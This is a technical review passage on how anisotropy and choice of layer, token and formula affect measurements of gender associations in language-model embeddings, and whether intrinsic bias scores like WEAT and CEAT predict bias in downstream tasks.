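Recent decoders are at least as anisotropic as GPT-2. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports average cosines of 0.86 for the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM and 0.99 for Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT. In tests by Husse and Spitz, the 560-million-parameter BLOOM had almost no gender association, while a version of OPT with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters had clear associations. If that smaller OPT also has a high average cosine, a high average cosine alone doesn't explain BLOOM's low scores.

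The same average similarity can also arise from different geometries. In the layers that Holmström and colleagues examined, two principal components accounted for 98% of the variation in Qwen3-8B, compared with 3,477 in OPT. If the average vector were subtracted, most of OPT's dimensions would probably contribute to a cosine, while two directions would still dominate in Qwen3. Information about a text's language lay largely outside those dominant directions, so methods that relied on them missed it, and they could miss information about gender for the same reason.

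Studies disagree about which layers of a decoder are most anisotropic, partly because they measure different things. According to *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), work from 2024 found that anisotropy peaks in the middle layers. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that the average cosine in CodeLlama, a decoder for program code, was lowest around the middle layers, though still above 0.74.

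Another measure is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along a single direction. One very long vector can raise this share to almost 100%. If 100 vectors are at right angles to one another, and 99 have length 1 while the other has length 1,000, their average cosine is 0, but more than 99.9% of the total squared length lies along one direction.

Something similar happens in real decoders. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that the vector of the first token becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times as long in the early layers of several models, and that this concentrates the squared length in the middle layers. When they blocked this growth in Llama 3 8B, the concentration largely disappeared. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a peak of this kind doesn't imply that *nurse* and *she* have become more similar.

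Researchers still dispute the causes of anisotropy. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations based on word frequency, grammar and training. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) found it in models for images and audio too, so the statistics of language cannot be the whole explanation. Anisotropy is not necessarily a defect, since *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that making vectors more anisotropic tended to improve performance across three language models and nine tasks. Researchers who compare layers therefore have to correct the measurement for anisotropy, but not necessarily change the model.

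### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction is to subtract the layer's average vector from every vector. If the average over a large body of text is (0, 0, 3), this turns (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) back into the original vectors for *he* and *she*. But if the researcher averages only those two words, they become (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which have a cosine of −1. The average should therefore come from varied text rather than from the word lists. Even then, subtracting it removes whatever most words have in common, which could include a general male association if the text mentions men much more often than women.

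Standardising goes a step further and also divides each dimension by its standard deviation in that layer:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Scaling each dimension to the same variance stops a dimension from dominating the similarity score just because its values vary widely. But it also gives every dimension equal weight, so it can shrink a large gender difference in a highly variable dimension and magnify noise in one that hardly varies.

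The all-but-the-top method subtracts the average vector and then removes the strongest principal components. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that the method's inventors found these components mostly reflected word frequency in static embeddings. But in a small set of sentences about men and women, gender could be one of the strongest components, and the method would then remove it.

Rank correlation replaces the numbers in each vector with their ranks before comparing two vectors. A value of 180 then counts only as the highest of 768, no matter how far it is above the rest. The method needs no additional text, but it discards the size of every difference, and the dominant dimensions still have the top or bottom ranks.

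Timkey and van Schijndel tested these four corrections against human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best and improved the match with the ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. Subtracting the average helped in most layers but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few dimensions still varied too much. All-but-the-top failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Ranking helped in every layer, though often less than standardising. After correction, the upper layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, whereas Bommasani and colleagues had reported in 2020 that the final layers matched them poorly. The similarity measure, rather than the model, can therefore cause the match to decline in deeper layers.

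A researcher can compare each score with a baseline from random word lists, without changing the vectors. To build the baseline, they replace the target words with random words many times and run the same test at the same layer. They then check how unusual the original score is compared with the random ones. This accounts for both the level and the range of the scores. But if a model associates most of its vocabulary with men, the random lists will share that association, and the comparison will hide it.

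Corrections that suppress the dominant dimensions are based on the assumption that these dimensions contain little of interest. Timkey and van Schijndel found some support for this in GPT-2 and XLNet, where zeroing single dimensions that dominated cosines had almost no effect on the models' predictions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, got a different result for the last layer of newer decoders. They removed all the dimensions with consistently extreme values at once, between 4 and 38 per model. Next-word accuracy fell from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but barely changed in OPT and Gemma.

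In most of the eight models, these dimensions raised the probability of frequent words such as *the*. They may therefore reflect what is likely to follow *nurse* more than what *nurse* means, which is a reason to exclude them from a measure of word association. But *he* and *she* are also frequent words, so excluding these dimensions could hide part of what affects the choice of pronoun.

Training for a specific task can also make a dominant dimension more important. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) reports that one such dimension in a fine-tuned GPT-2 was enough to perform most of the tested tasks with only a 3% drop in performance. In BERT, a single dimension was not enough for most tasks.

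### The maximum-margin subspace

Another approach is to replace cosine similarity with a direction that a classifier learns separately at each layer. Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, did this for pleasantness. They fed 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words to a model one at a time and trained a support vector classifier, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest words on either side. The direction $u$ at right angles to that boundary is the maximum-margin subspace, here a single line. A word with vector $v$ gets this score:

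$$S(v,u)=\frac{v\cdot u}{u\cdot u}$$

The classifier would find the direction (1, −1, 0) for *he* at (1, 0, 3) and *she* at (0, 1, 3). This direction multiplies the shared component by zero, so the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, the same as they would be without that component.

To validate the method, the researchers compared its scores for 399 words with human ratings of pleasantness. They did the same with WEAT's cosine-based score for single words. The table gives each score's correlation with the human ratings in each model's best layer and top layer.

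| Model | Cosine, best layer | Cosine, top layer | Learned direction, best layer | Learned direction, top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| T5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| ALBERT | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| XLNet | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The learned direction scores higher than cosine in every top layer, by as much as 0.34 in XLNet. Its scores still decline towards the top, especially in ALBERT and RoBERTa, so distorted cosines do not explain the whole decline. Nor does its advantage over cosine come entirely from handling anisotropy. At XLNet's input, where random words have an average cosine of only 0.04, the learned direction scored 0.80 against 0.74 for cosine. Part of the improvement probably comes from the 50 labelled training words, from which the classifier learns which dimensions matter.

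The method also works on more recent chat models. Zhang and colleagues obtained correlations from 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B when they used the last token of each word. When they used the first token, the correlation fell to 0.37 in both models, so the choice of token still matters after correcting for geometry.

Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues say their method loses no information because it does not alter the vectors. But each score uses only a word's position along one line, so a version for gender would miss any gender information elsewhere in the vector.

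Raw scores cannot be compared directly across layers because they depend on the length of each layer's vectors. If every vector in a layer doubled in length, the classifier's weights would halve and the scores would be four times as large, even though the words' relative positions had not changed. Effect sizes remove this difference by dividing by the spread of the scores.

The subspace was validated for pleasantness rather than gender. A gender subspace would need its own check at every layer against independent data, such as the percentage of women among people with each first name.

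## In which layers do gender associations appear?

The layers in which gender associations appear depend on the formula and on which token's vector the researchers read. In BERT, three formulas each give a different pattern across the layers for the same occupation words. In newer decoders, some studies find the strongest effects in the early layers and others in the late ones, partly because they read vectors at different positions in the sentence.

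### Three formulas for the same vectors

Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, compared several bias formulas at every layer of nine models from the BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT families. They first gave each word a single fixed vector per layer so that they could apply formulas designed for word2vec. For *nurse*, for example, they took 20 Wikipedia sentences containing the word, computed its vector in each sentence and averaged the results. If the tokenizer had split a word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces too.

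Averaging cancels out much of what individual sentences contribute, so the scores describe a word's typical association. Averaging also affects some layers more than others. When the researchers compared cosines with human ratings of verb similarity, BERT-base matched the ratings best at layer 1 with 10,000 sentences in total, but at layer 4 with 500,000. They concluded that vectors in later layers vary more between sentences and therefore gain more from averaging. The bias scores were fairly stable with 20, 50 or 100 sentences per word.

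Two of the formulas come from Garg and colleagues (2018). They average the vectors of the male words into one vector, $\mu_m$, and those of the female words into another, $\mu_f$. For a list $N$ of occupations, one version compares cosines and the other compares distances:

$$\text{Garg}_{\cos}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\big|\cos(w,\mu_m)-\cos(w,\mu_f)\big|$$

$$\text{Garg}_{\text{dist}}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\Big|\,\lVert w-\mu_m\rVert-\lVert w-\mu_f\rVert\,\Big|$$

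Manzini and colleagues (2019) wanted a formula that also works for more than two groups, such as several religions. In the form that Bommasani and colleagues used, with male words $M$ and female words $F$, it is:

$$\text{Manzini}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\left|\frac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{mean}_{a\in M}\cos(w,a)+\operatorname{mean}_{a\in F}\cos(w,a)\right)\right|$$

The Garg formulas subtract the female similarity from the male one, while the Manzini formula adds them. In an invented two-dimensional space with *he* at (4, 1), *she* at (1, 4) and *nurse* at (2, 3), subtracting gives a negative score because *nurse* is closer to *she*. Adding gives a score that would be the same if *he* and *she* swapped positions, so it doesn't show which gender the word is closer to.

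| Word | Garg, cosine | Garg, distance | Manzini |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nurse* at (2, 3) | 0.20 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| A neutral word at (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| *nurse*, with every vector twice as long | 0.20 | 2.83 | 0.84 |

The neutral word lies exactly between *he* and *she*, yet it gets a higher Manzini score than *nurse*. The last row shows that the distance formula also depends on the lengths of the vectors.

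In BERT-base, the Manzini score for gender rose steadily to a peak at layer 11, the second-to-last layer, and then fell slightly. The distance score was high in the earliest and latest layers and lower in between. The score from the cosine version of Garg's formula was nearly flat across layers. Changing the list of target words or gendered words raised or lowered the scores but had little effect on the shape of each curve. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the formulas are "dramatically inconsistent" with one another, and that researchers can't properly judge a debiasing method without a reliable measure of bias before and after it is applied.

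### How a shared direction explains much of the conflict

The vectors in a layer tend to point in similar directions, which directly affects the Manzini score because the formula averages similarities. The average cosine that Timkey and van Schijndel found between random tokens in BERT-base follows a similar course to the Manzini score, peaking at layer 11 and falling at layer 12. The peak in the Manzini score is therefore weak evidence that gender associations are strongest there, since two lists of unrelated words would probably produce a similar peak.

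The scores for other social groups support this explanation. For occupations in RoBERTa-base, the Manzini score was 0.86 for gender, 0.82 for race and 0.84 for religion. It seems unlikely that occupations are linked almost equally strongly to *she*, to surnames like *Garcia* and to religious words like *gospel*. In word2vec, where a shared direction plays a much smaller role, the three scores were 0.22, 0.07 and 0.14.

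RoBERTa-base also shows the clearest disagreement between two formulas. With gendered words in matched pairs, it has the highest Manzini score of all the models and the lowest score on Garg's cosine formula. A large component shared by the embeddings can produce both results, because it raises a word's cosines with all the gendered words and shrinks the differences between those cosines.

If that is what happened, dividing the difference by the room that the shared similarity leaves for it should bring the models' scores closer together. The last column below divides the Garg score by 1 minus the Manzini score, using the Manzini score as a rough estimate of the shared similarity. The first two columns are the scores Bommasani and colleagues published for the layer a quarter of the way through each transformer (layer 3 in a 12-layer model).

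| Model | Manzini | Garg, cosine | Garg, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.855 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.851 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.646 | 0.018 | 0.051 |
| XLNet-base | 0.337 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| BERT-base | 0.319 | 0.031 | 0.045 |
| word2vec | 0.240 | 0.075 | 0.099 |

BERT's score is almost four times as high as RoBERTa's before rescaling, but slightly lower afterwards. Rescaling is too crude to justify a new ranking, because occupations and gendered words all refer to people and are probably more alike than random words. It also doesn't remove the effect of the word list. With a longer, unpaired list of gendered words, GPT-2 medium's score drops from 0.095 to 0.027, while RoBERTa and BERT score 0.039 and 0.037.

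The same reasoning applies to the flat curve in BERT. The average cosine between random tokens rises from 0.07 at the input to 0.51 at layer 11, so the gap between that average and the maximum of 1 shrinks from 0.93 to 0.49. The curve from Garg's cosine formula could therefore stay flat even if the association nearly doubled relative to that gap.

The two peaks of the distance formula are harder to explain, because they might mean that occupations differ more in gender at those layers or just that the vectors there are longer. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues warn that comparing these scores between layers may be improper. When they gave all vectors the same length, the formula ranked the models in the same order as the cosine version. The distances can also be unstable. GPT-2 small scored 25.9 with the paired gendered words and 2.1 with the unpaired ones. This may be because words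 like *he* often start a sentence, where GPT-2 produces unusual vectors.

Even a perfectly corrected curve would not isolate stereotypes, because the list of occupations includes words that are gendered by definition, such as *actress*, *businessman*, *waitress*, *nun* and *dad*. The absolute values also hide the direction of each association, so a layer in which *nurse* was associated with men could score as high as one in which it was associated with women.

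The researchers also computed Bolukbasi and colleagues' direct bias, but they doubt its reliability here because the first principal component explained less than 35% of the variation for most of the models. BERT's two sizes were trained on the same text, yet their layer curves differed sharply under every formula. The training text alone therefore can't determine where a gender association appears, so there is little reason to expect the same layer to be best in every model.

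### Averaging the layers instead of choosing one

Some researchers combine all the layers instead of choosing one. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) computes WEAT separately at each layer of BERT and reports the average effect size. An average of 0.5 could come from a moderate association at every layer, or from a strong one in half of them and none in the rest.

*Global Voices, Local Biases* averages the vectors rather than the scores. The study extends WEAT to 24 languages in a dataset named WEATHub, and its researchers compared ten ways of getting a word's vector. Nine used BERT, with vectors from the input layer, the second-to-last layer, the last layer or an average of all layers. The tenth was FastText, a program for static embeddings. To choose between them, they calculated a score they call sensitivity:

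$$\rho_i=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}V_{ijk}$$

For method $i$, $V_{ijk}$ is the variance of the cosine distances between the words in list $k$ of test $j$. There are six tests with four lists each. A method is sensitive if it places some words in a list close together and others far apart. The researchers argue that such a method will react more to changes in the lists, for example when a translator replaces a word.

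BERT's input layer was the most sensitive, closely followed by FastText. The average of all hidden layers came next, and the researchers chose that average because they wanted contextual embeddings. This doesn't show that averaging is best for finding gender associations, because sensitivity doesn't account for the difference between male and female words, and the researchers say it doesn't measure bias.

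Sensitivity also depends on the shared direction, because a large shared component reduces the variance of the cosines. That component is weak in BERT's input layer, which gives the layer an advantage on this measure regardless of what it contains about gender.

The WEAT results show that the layer can affect whether a score is positive or negative. Scores for Chinese and Japanese were consistently positive across the tests when the vectors came from BERT's hidden layers, but mixed or negative when they came from the input layer or FastText. The tests covered flowers and weapons as well as gender, so this pattern is not about gender alone.

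### Debiasing the first, last or all layers

If a gender association were located in one layer, removing it there should be enough. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and three other models further to reduce gender bias, and varied the layer at which they applied the training penalty. For layer $i$, the penalty is:

$$L_i=\sum_{t}\sum_{x}\sum_{a}\big(v_i(a)\cdot E_i(t,x)\big)^2$$

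Here $E_i(t,x)$ is the vector of a target word $t$, such as *nurse*, in sentence $x$, and $v_i(a)$ is the average vector of a gendered word $a$, such as *she*. The penalty is zero when every target word is at right angles to every gendered word. A second penalty discourages changes to the vectors in sentences that contain gendered words, so that the model keeps their meaning.

The table gives SEAT scores for the version of the method that works on the vectors of individual words. The last row is the paper's "random" baseline.

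| Layers debiased | BERT: career | BERT: maths | BERT: science | RoBERTa: career | RoBERTa: maths | RoBERTa: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| First | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Last | 1.02 | −1.18 | 0.47 | 1.17 | −0.60 | 0.45 |
| All | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Random baseline | 1.16 | −0.08 | −0.29 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

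Debiasing all layers reduced the career score most, by 35% in BERT and 58% in RoBERTa. Debiasing only the last layer hardly changed the career score in either model, but it moved BERT's maths score from 0.18 to −1.18, a much stronger association in the opposite direction. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that debiasing all layers works best.

Part of the apparent debiasing may come from disturbing the model, because the random baseline also lowered RoBERTa's maths and science scores by more than 60%. RoBERTa's average result on five language tasks fell from 80.6 to 68.7 after debiasing at all layers, and to 66.5 in the baseline. BERT's average fell only from 75.8 to 74.9.

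The experiment is also poor evidence about where the associations are. A penalty on the last layer can change the parameters of every layer below it, because they all affect the final vector. "Debiasing the last layer" therefore means correcting the model's final vectors, even if the changes that do so are in earlier layers. Like the Manzini formula, the penalty also applies to any similarity to *he* or *she*, even if *nurse* is equally similar to both, so some of what it removes is probably the shared direction.

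### Text-only decoders

Recent studies of decoders often train a classifier on each layer's vectors, or change a vector and observe the effect on the output. They rarely run WEAT at each layer. Their results seem to conflict because the studies examine different tokens.

In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for stereotypes about nine attributes, including gender, in the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. For each attribute, they had ChatGPT write 1,000 sentences ending with a social group, then removed the group, as in "The violence was carried out by a" for religion. They recorded the probability Llama gave each group as the next word. At every layer, they then trained a small classifier to predict those probabilities from the last token's output from the feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

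The classifiers' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, tended to rise with depth until the last two layers, where they typically fell. For physical appearance, the nine best layers were between 19 and 30, with an average score of 0.92. But the average over all 32 layers was 0.85, so the early layers can't have scored much lower than the best ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model encodes stereotypes mainly in its middle and deeper layers.

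But the scores measure how well a layer predicts the model's answer, not how stereotyped the layer is. A classifier could do equally well if the model's answers consistently contradicted the stereotypes. The scores should also rise somewhat with depth, because the later layers are closer to the answer. In the example, the classifier reads the vector of *a*, which contains no information about violence until attention adds it from earlier words.

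Cyberey and colleagues' gender direction fits the same pattern. They also built it from the model's own answers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it predicted the answers best at layer 25 of 32.

*BiasEdit* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it traces gender bias in GPT-2 medium mainly to the lowest of the model's 24 layers. The feed-forward networks in layers 0 to 5 had the largest effect on the output, with a peak at layer 5, while the effect of attention varied little. The paper's explanation is that these layers store which words occur together in the training text.

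However, the same analysis found that while gendered words had the most influence in the early layers, the token just before a gendered word had a strong influence in the upper layers. A decoder predicts the gendered word at that preceding token. The upper-layer result therefore agrees with the one for Llama 2, and the early-layer result concerns a different position in the sentence. A plausible explanation is that a decoder computes a word's meaning at the word's own position, and that later layers use this information at the position where they predict the next word.

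One result from medical text falls between the two extremes. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) examines patient descriptions that OLMo-7B-Instruct wrote for a given disease. The researchers replaced one layer's contribution to the last piece of the disease's name, such as *sclerosis*, with its contribution to the word *Male*. At layer 18, this turned female patients into male ones and left the rest of the description largely the same. To get this effect, they had to at least double the strength of the inserted vector, so the result is better evidence that layer 18 can carry gender to the output than of how much gender information is normally there.

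Experiments of this kind don't always identify a single layer. *It's How You Ask* tested whether phrasing associated with men or women affects a 28-layer version of Llama 3.2. Classifiers detected the phrasing from layer 1 and did best at layer 5. The researchers also replaced a layer's vectors with those from a differently phrased prompt and measured how much the output changed. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions, the change was between 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0 to 7 and still 5.4 at layer 22. This decline of about 17% is gradual, and a replacement in an early layer can affect more of the layers after it. The experiment also tested the phrasing of prompts, which is different from the gender association of a word like *nurse*.

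### Following occupations through vision-language models

The most detailed recent study of layers, *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026), used images rather than occupation words. It tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that take both images and text. These models cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector, which passes through the same layers as the word vectors. The images covered 15 occupations and showed people whose gender was not visible, for example because they faced away.

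The researchers' measure, the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), compares each patch with gendered words. They convert the patch's vector at a given layer into a form comparable with the model's text vectors, then find the 20 nearest words in a list of 21 male and 21 female words. With $g_i=1$ for a female word and $g_i=-1$ for a male one, the score is:

$$\text{LALS}(t,\ell)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{N}_k}g_i,\qquad k=20$$

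If 15 of the nearest words are female and 5 are male, patch $t$ scores 0.5 at layer $\ell$. The image's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction. Because LALS depends only on which words are nearest, a shared component that raised all the cosines equally would not affect it. LALS is therefore easier to compare between layers than a raw cosine, although the conversion into text vectors may be less reliable in the early layers.

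Shuffling the male and female labels removed 98% of the signal, so the scores depend on the gender of the words. The researchers then compared the scores with the models' answers to a forced choice between male and female for the person's gender.

| Occupations | LALS through the layers | Most common guess |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter, construction worker | Male from the start, often more so in later layers | Male |
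| Nurse, makeup artist | Female, with a peak of 50% to 80% at 70–80% of the depth, still female at the end | Female |
| Florist, hairdresser, preschool teacher | Female at 25% to 40% in the middle layers, then falling sharply, in several cases to the male side | Male |

Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers suppress female associations but not male ones. They found no occupation with a male association inside the model but a female guess. A milder decline in female associations also appeared in a version of one model without instruction training, which suggests that the models acquired it in their original training.

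The division into three groups makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The researchers put an occupation in the last group if its score was female in the middle layers and the four models together mostly guessed male, so every occupation in that group has a female signal in the middle layers by definition. Some occupations in different groups also had similar guesses. Averaged over the four models, the guess was female for 57% of the nurses and 47% of the preschool teachers, which put them in different groups. Both Qwen models guessed female for most of the preschool teachers.

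An intervention provides more definite evidence that the middle layers affect a model's guesses about gender. Removing a gender direction from the image patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL lowered the share of nurses that the model called female from 65% to 30%, and the share of pilots from 45% to 30%. The model still called 30% of each group female, so this direction at this layer isn't the only source of its guesses.

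The trend in Qwen2-VL's late layers can reverse when the input is text instead of images. When the researchers gave the model only the names of occupations, the female signal for *nurse*, *florist* and *librarian* grew stronger towards the output.

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that gender words in a question about an image have their effect mainly in the deep layers. The researchers asked whether the photo showed a person of a stated gender and occupation, then switched the gender and measured how much of the change in the probability of "yes" passed through each layer. The share was near zero in the shallow layers and dominant in the deep ones. At layer 31, it ranged from 58% to 96%, depending on how they reduced the vector to a single number. They used the last token's vector, which has to receive the gender from an earlier word, so the first layers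 were likely to show a low share anyway. The test also concerns stated gender rather than job stereotypes.

### Which patterns recur

The best-supported finding is that the layers where gender associations appear depend on token position. In text-only decoders, gender information tends to appear in early or middle layers at the words that carry it, and in later layers at the token where the model makes its prediction. A single analysis of GPT-2 medium found both patterns, so differences between models cannot be the only explanation.

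Measures of gender association also often fall near the last layers, but this probably has several causes. In BERT, the Manzini score falls at the last layer along with the similarity of random words. In Llama 2, the accuracy of a classifier falls, and in the vision-language models only the female side of the signal does. Female associations of occupation words grew towards the output in Qwen2-VL, so there is no general rule that models suppress gender in their last layers.

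No single layer has the strongest gender associations in every model, and even within BERT-base the strongest layer depends on the formula used to measure them. A more decisive test would measure the effect size at every layer for both the occupation word and the prediction position, using one model and one set of word lists. Repeating the test with random word lists would show how much of the effect at each layer comes from the geometry of the embedding space.

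## Do the measured associations predict what a model does?

Gender associations in a model's vectors predict its behaviour in some settings, mainly when researchers measure them with the same words the task uses. Scores from general lists, such as career and family words, have shown no reliable connection with bias in applications. Researchers call measures of a model's internal vectors, such as WEAT, SEAT and CEAT, intrinsic. Extrinsic measures assess what the model does on a task, for example by comparing how often a hiring system rejects qualified women and qualified men.

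Whether a bias is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on where it lies, while *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) explains that whether it is implicit or explicit depends on how openly a model expresses it. For example, a hiring system that gives women lower scores without mentioning gender has a bias that is both extrinsic and implicit.

Extrinsic measures usually compare a system's performance for two groups. Recall is the share of relevant cases that the system finds, precision is the share of its findings that are correct, and the F1 score combines the two. In the WinoBias sentences, a system has to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and the usual bias score is:

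$$\text{bias}=F_1(\text{stereotypical})-F_1(\text{anti-stereotypical})$$

A system that scores 0.80 when the pronoun fits the job's stereotype and 0.65 when it doesn't has a bias of 0.15.

### What the correlation studies found

By 2020, dozens of papers were using WEAT or SEAT, often to show that a debiasing method worked. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no research confirming that a lower score led to less bias in applications. They tested this with static embeddings (word2vec and fastText), not contextual ones.

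The researchers trained a set of vectors, computed WEAT, and measured bias in a system that used the vectors to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech. Then they made the vectors more or less biased and repeated both measurements. One method of altering the vectors was to change the training text, for example by removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken a stereotype. The other was to change the finished vectors, for example by moving *she* away from *housekeeper* and towards *analyst*. Each altered set of vectors gave one point on a graph of WEAT against bias in the task.

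No pattern held across tasks, languages and types of vector. For English pronouns, word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation and fastText showed none. For recall in detecting English hate speech, the correlation was positive when the researchers altered the finished vectors but negative when they altered the training text. For gender in Spanish hate speech, they found no positive correlation under any condition. They concluded that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in debiasing.

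They also argued that contextual models were unlikely to show a clearer relationship, because more layers add complexity. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. The intrinsic measures were CEAT, with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the masked-probability score of Kurita and colleagues. The extrinsic measures covered how models detected toxic text and hate speech, and the toxicity and sentiment of text the models wrote. The table gives the correlations for gender.

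| Behaviour | CEAT | Masked probability | CEAT with toxicity words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic text | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Detecting hate speech | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

The correlations for ordinary CEAT are all close to zero, but 19 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The last two rows use only 12 models, because the other seven were unsuitable for generating text. With 12 models, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and a result of 0.21 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.7.

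The researchers also correlated the variance of the scores across groups, which doesn't show which group scored higher. A model that favours men and one that favours women by the same amount would count as equally biased. Another problem is that the extrinsic scores can change with the model's settings. When Cao and colleagues raised the randomness setting for GPT-2's word choice from 0.5 to 1, the share of its sentences classed as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

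*Towards a Comprehensive Understanding and Accurate Evaluation of Societal Biases* (Silva, Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2021) compared WEAT with two tests of a model's predictions. One compares the likelihood of whole sentences about men and women feeling an emotion, such as anger or joy. The other compares how well male and female words fit a gap in such a sentence, after correcting for the model's general preference for one or the other.

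All 21 of their models had a positive career score in WEAT, from 0.14 to 1.64. In their published figures, this score has a correlation of about −0.42 with the sentence-likelihood score for anger. The correlation is negative because of the difference between models that ignore capital letters and models that don't. Those that ignore capitals average 1.46 on the career score and −0.1 on the anger score, while the others average 0.50 and 4.4. Within the two groups, the correlation is close to zero.

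Silva and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to choose the most plausible ending for a sentence, once normally and once with a penalty for high WEAT scores. Positive scores in the table favour men.

| Test | Normal training | With the WEAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, career and family | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| WEAT, science and arts | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Sentence likelihood, anger | 14.4 | −7.7 |
| Gap filling, anger | 10.6 | 37.3 |

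The penalty nearly eliminated the WEAT effect, but it reversed one of the other two biases and more than tripled the second. A developer who checked only WEAT would have concluded that the model was nearly unbiased. The experiment is weaker evidence that WEAT measures nothing useful, because its word lists concern careers, maths and science, while the other two tests concern emotions. There is little reason to expect that moving *physics* to an equal distance from *he* and *she* would change which pronoun a model associates with anger. Silva and colleagues also describe the method as neutralising "word-piece embeddings", so the penalty may have corrected only the input vectors, not the contextual ones.

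### Did the two sides measure the same bias?

The same mismatch affects the other two studies. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared associations with mathematics and the arts with a pronoun task about occupations. Cao and colleagues noticed the problem in their own study and repeated CEAT with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words hand-picked from the text of one of the extrinsic tests. For gender, CEAT's correlation with the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Its correlations with the two detection tasks stayed weak, so matching the words did not always help.

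Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, tested the explanation more directly. They used word2vec and fastText because these are small enough to train many times, and produced 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias. For the pronoun task, they computed WEAT with the WinoBias occupations and *he*, *him*, *she* and *her*. For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about men or women. The table gives the rank correlations with the difference in F1 score.

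| Task | Matched words, word2vec | Matched words, fastText | Career list, word2vec | Career list, fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, without grammatical clues | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| Pronouns, with grammatical clues | 0.91 | 0.89 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Hate speech about men and women | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.00 |

WEAT predicted the bias in pronoun resolution well with matched words, but not at all with the career, maths or science lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had suggested that fastText behaved unpredictably because it builds words from smaller pieces, but here it did as well as word2vec.

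Katô and Miyao suggest that WEAT works for pronouns because the task is so similar to the test, as the system has to link *she* or *he* with an occupation. A hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, because that depends on the whole tweet. This would also explain why matched words helped so little with hate speech.

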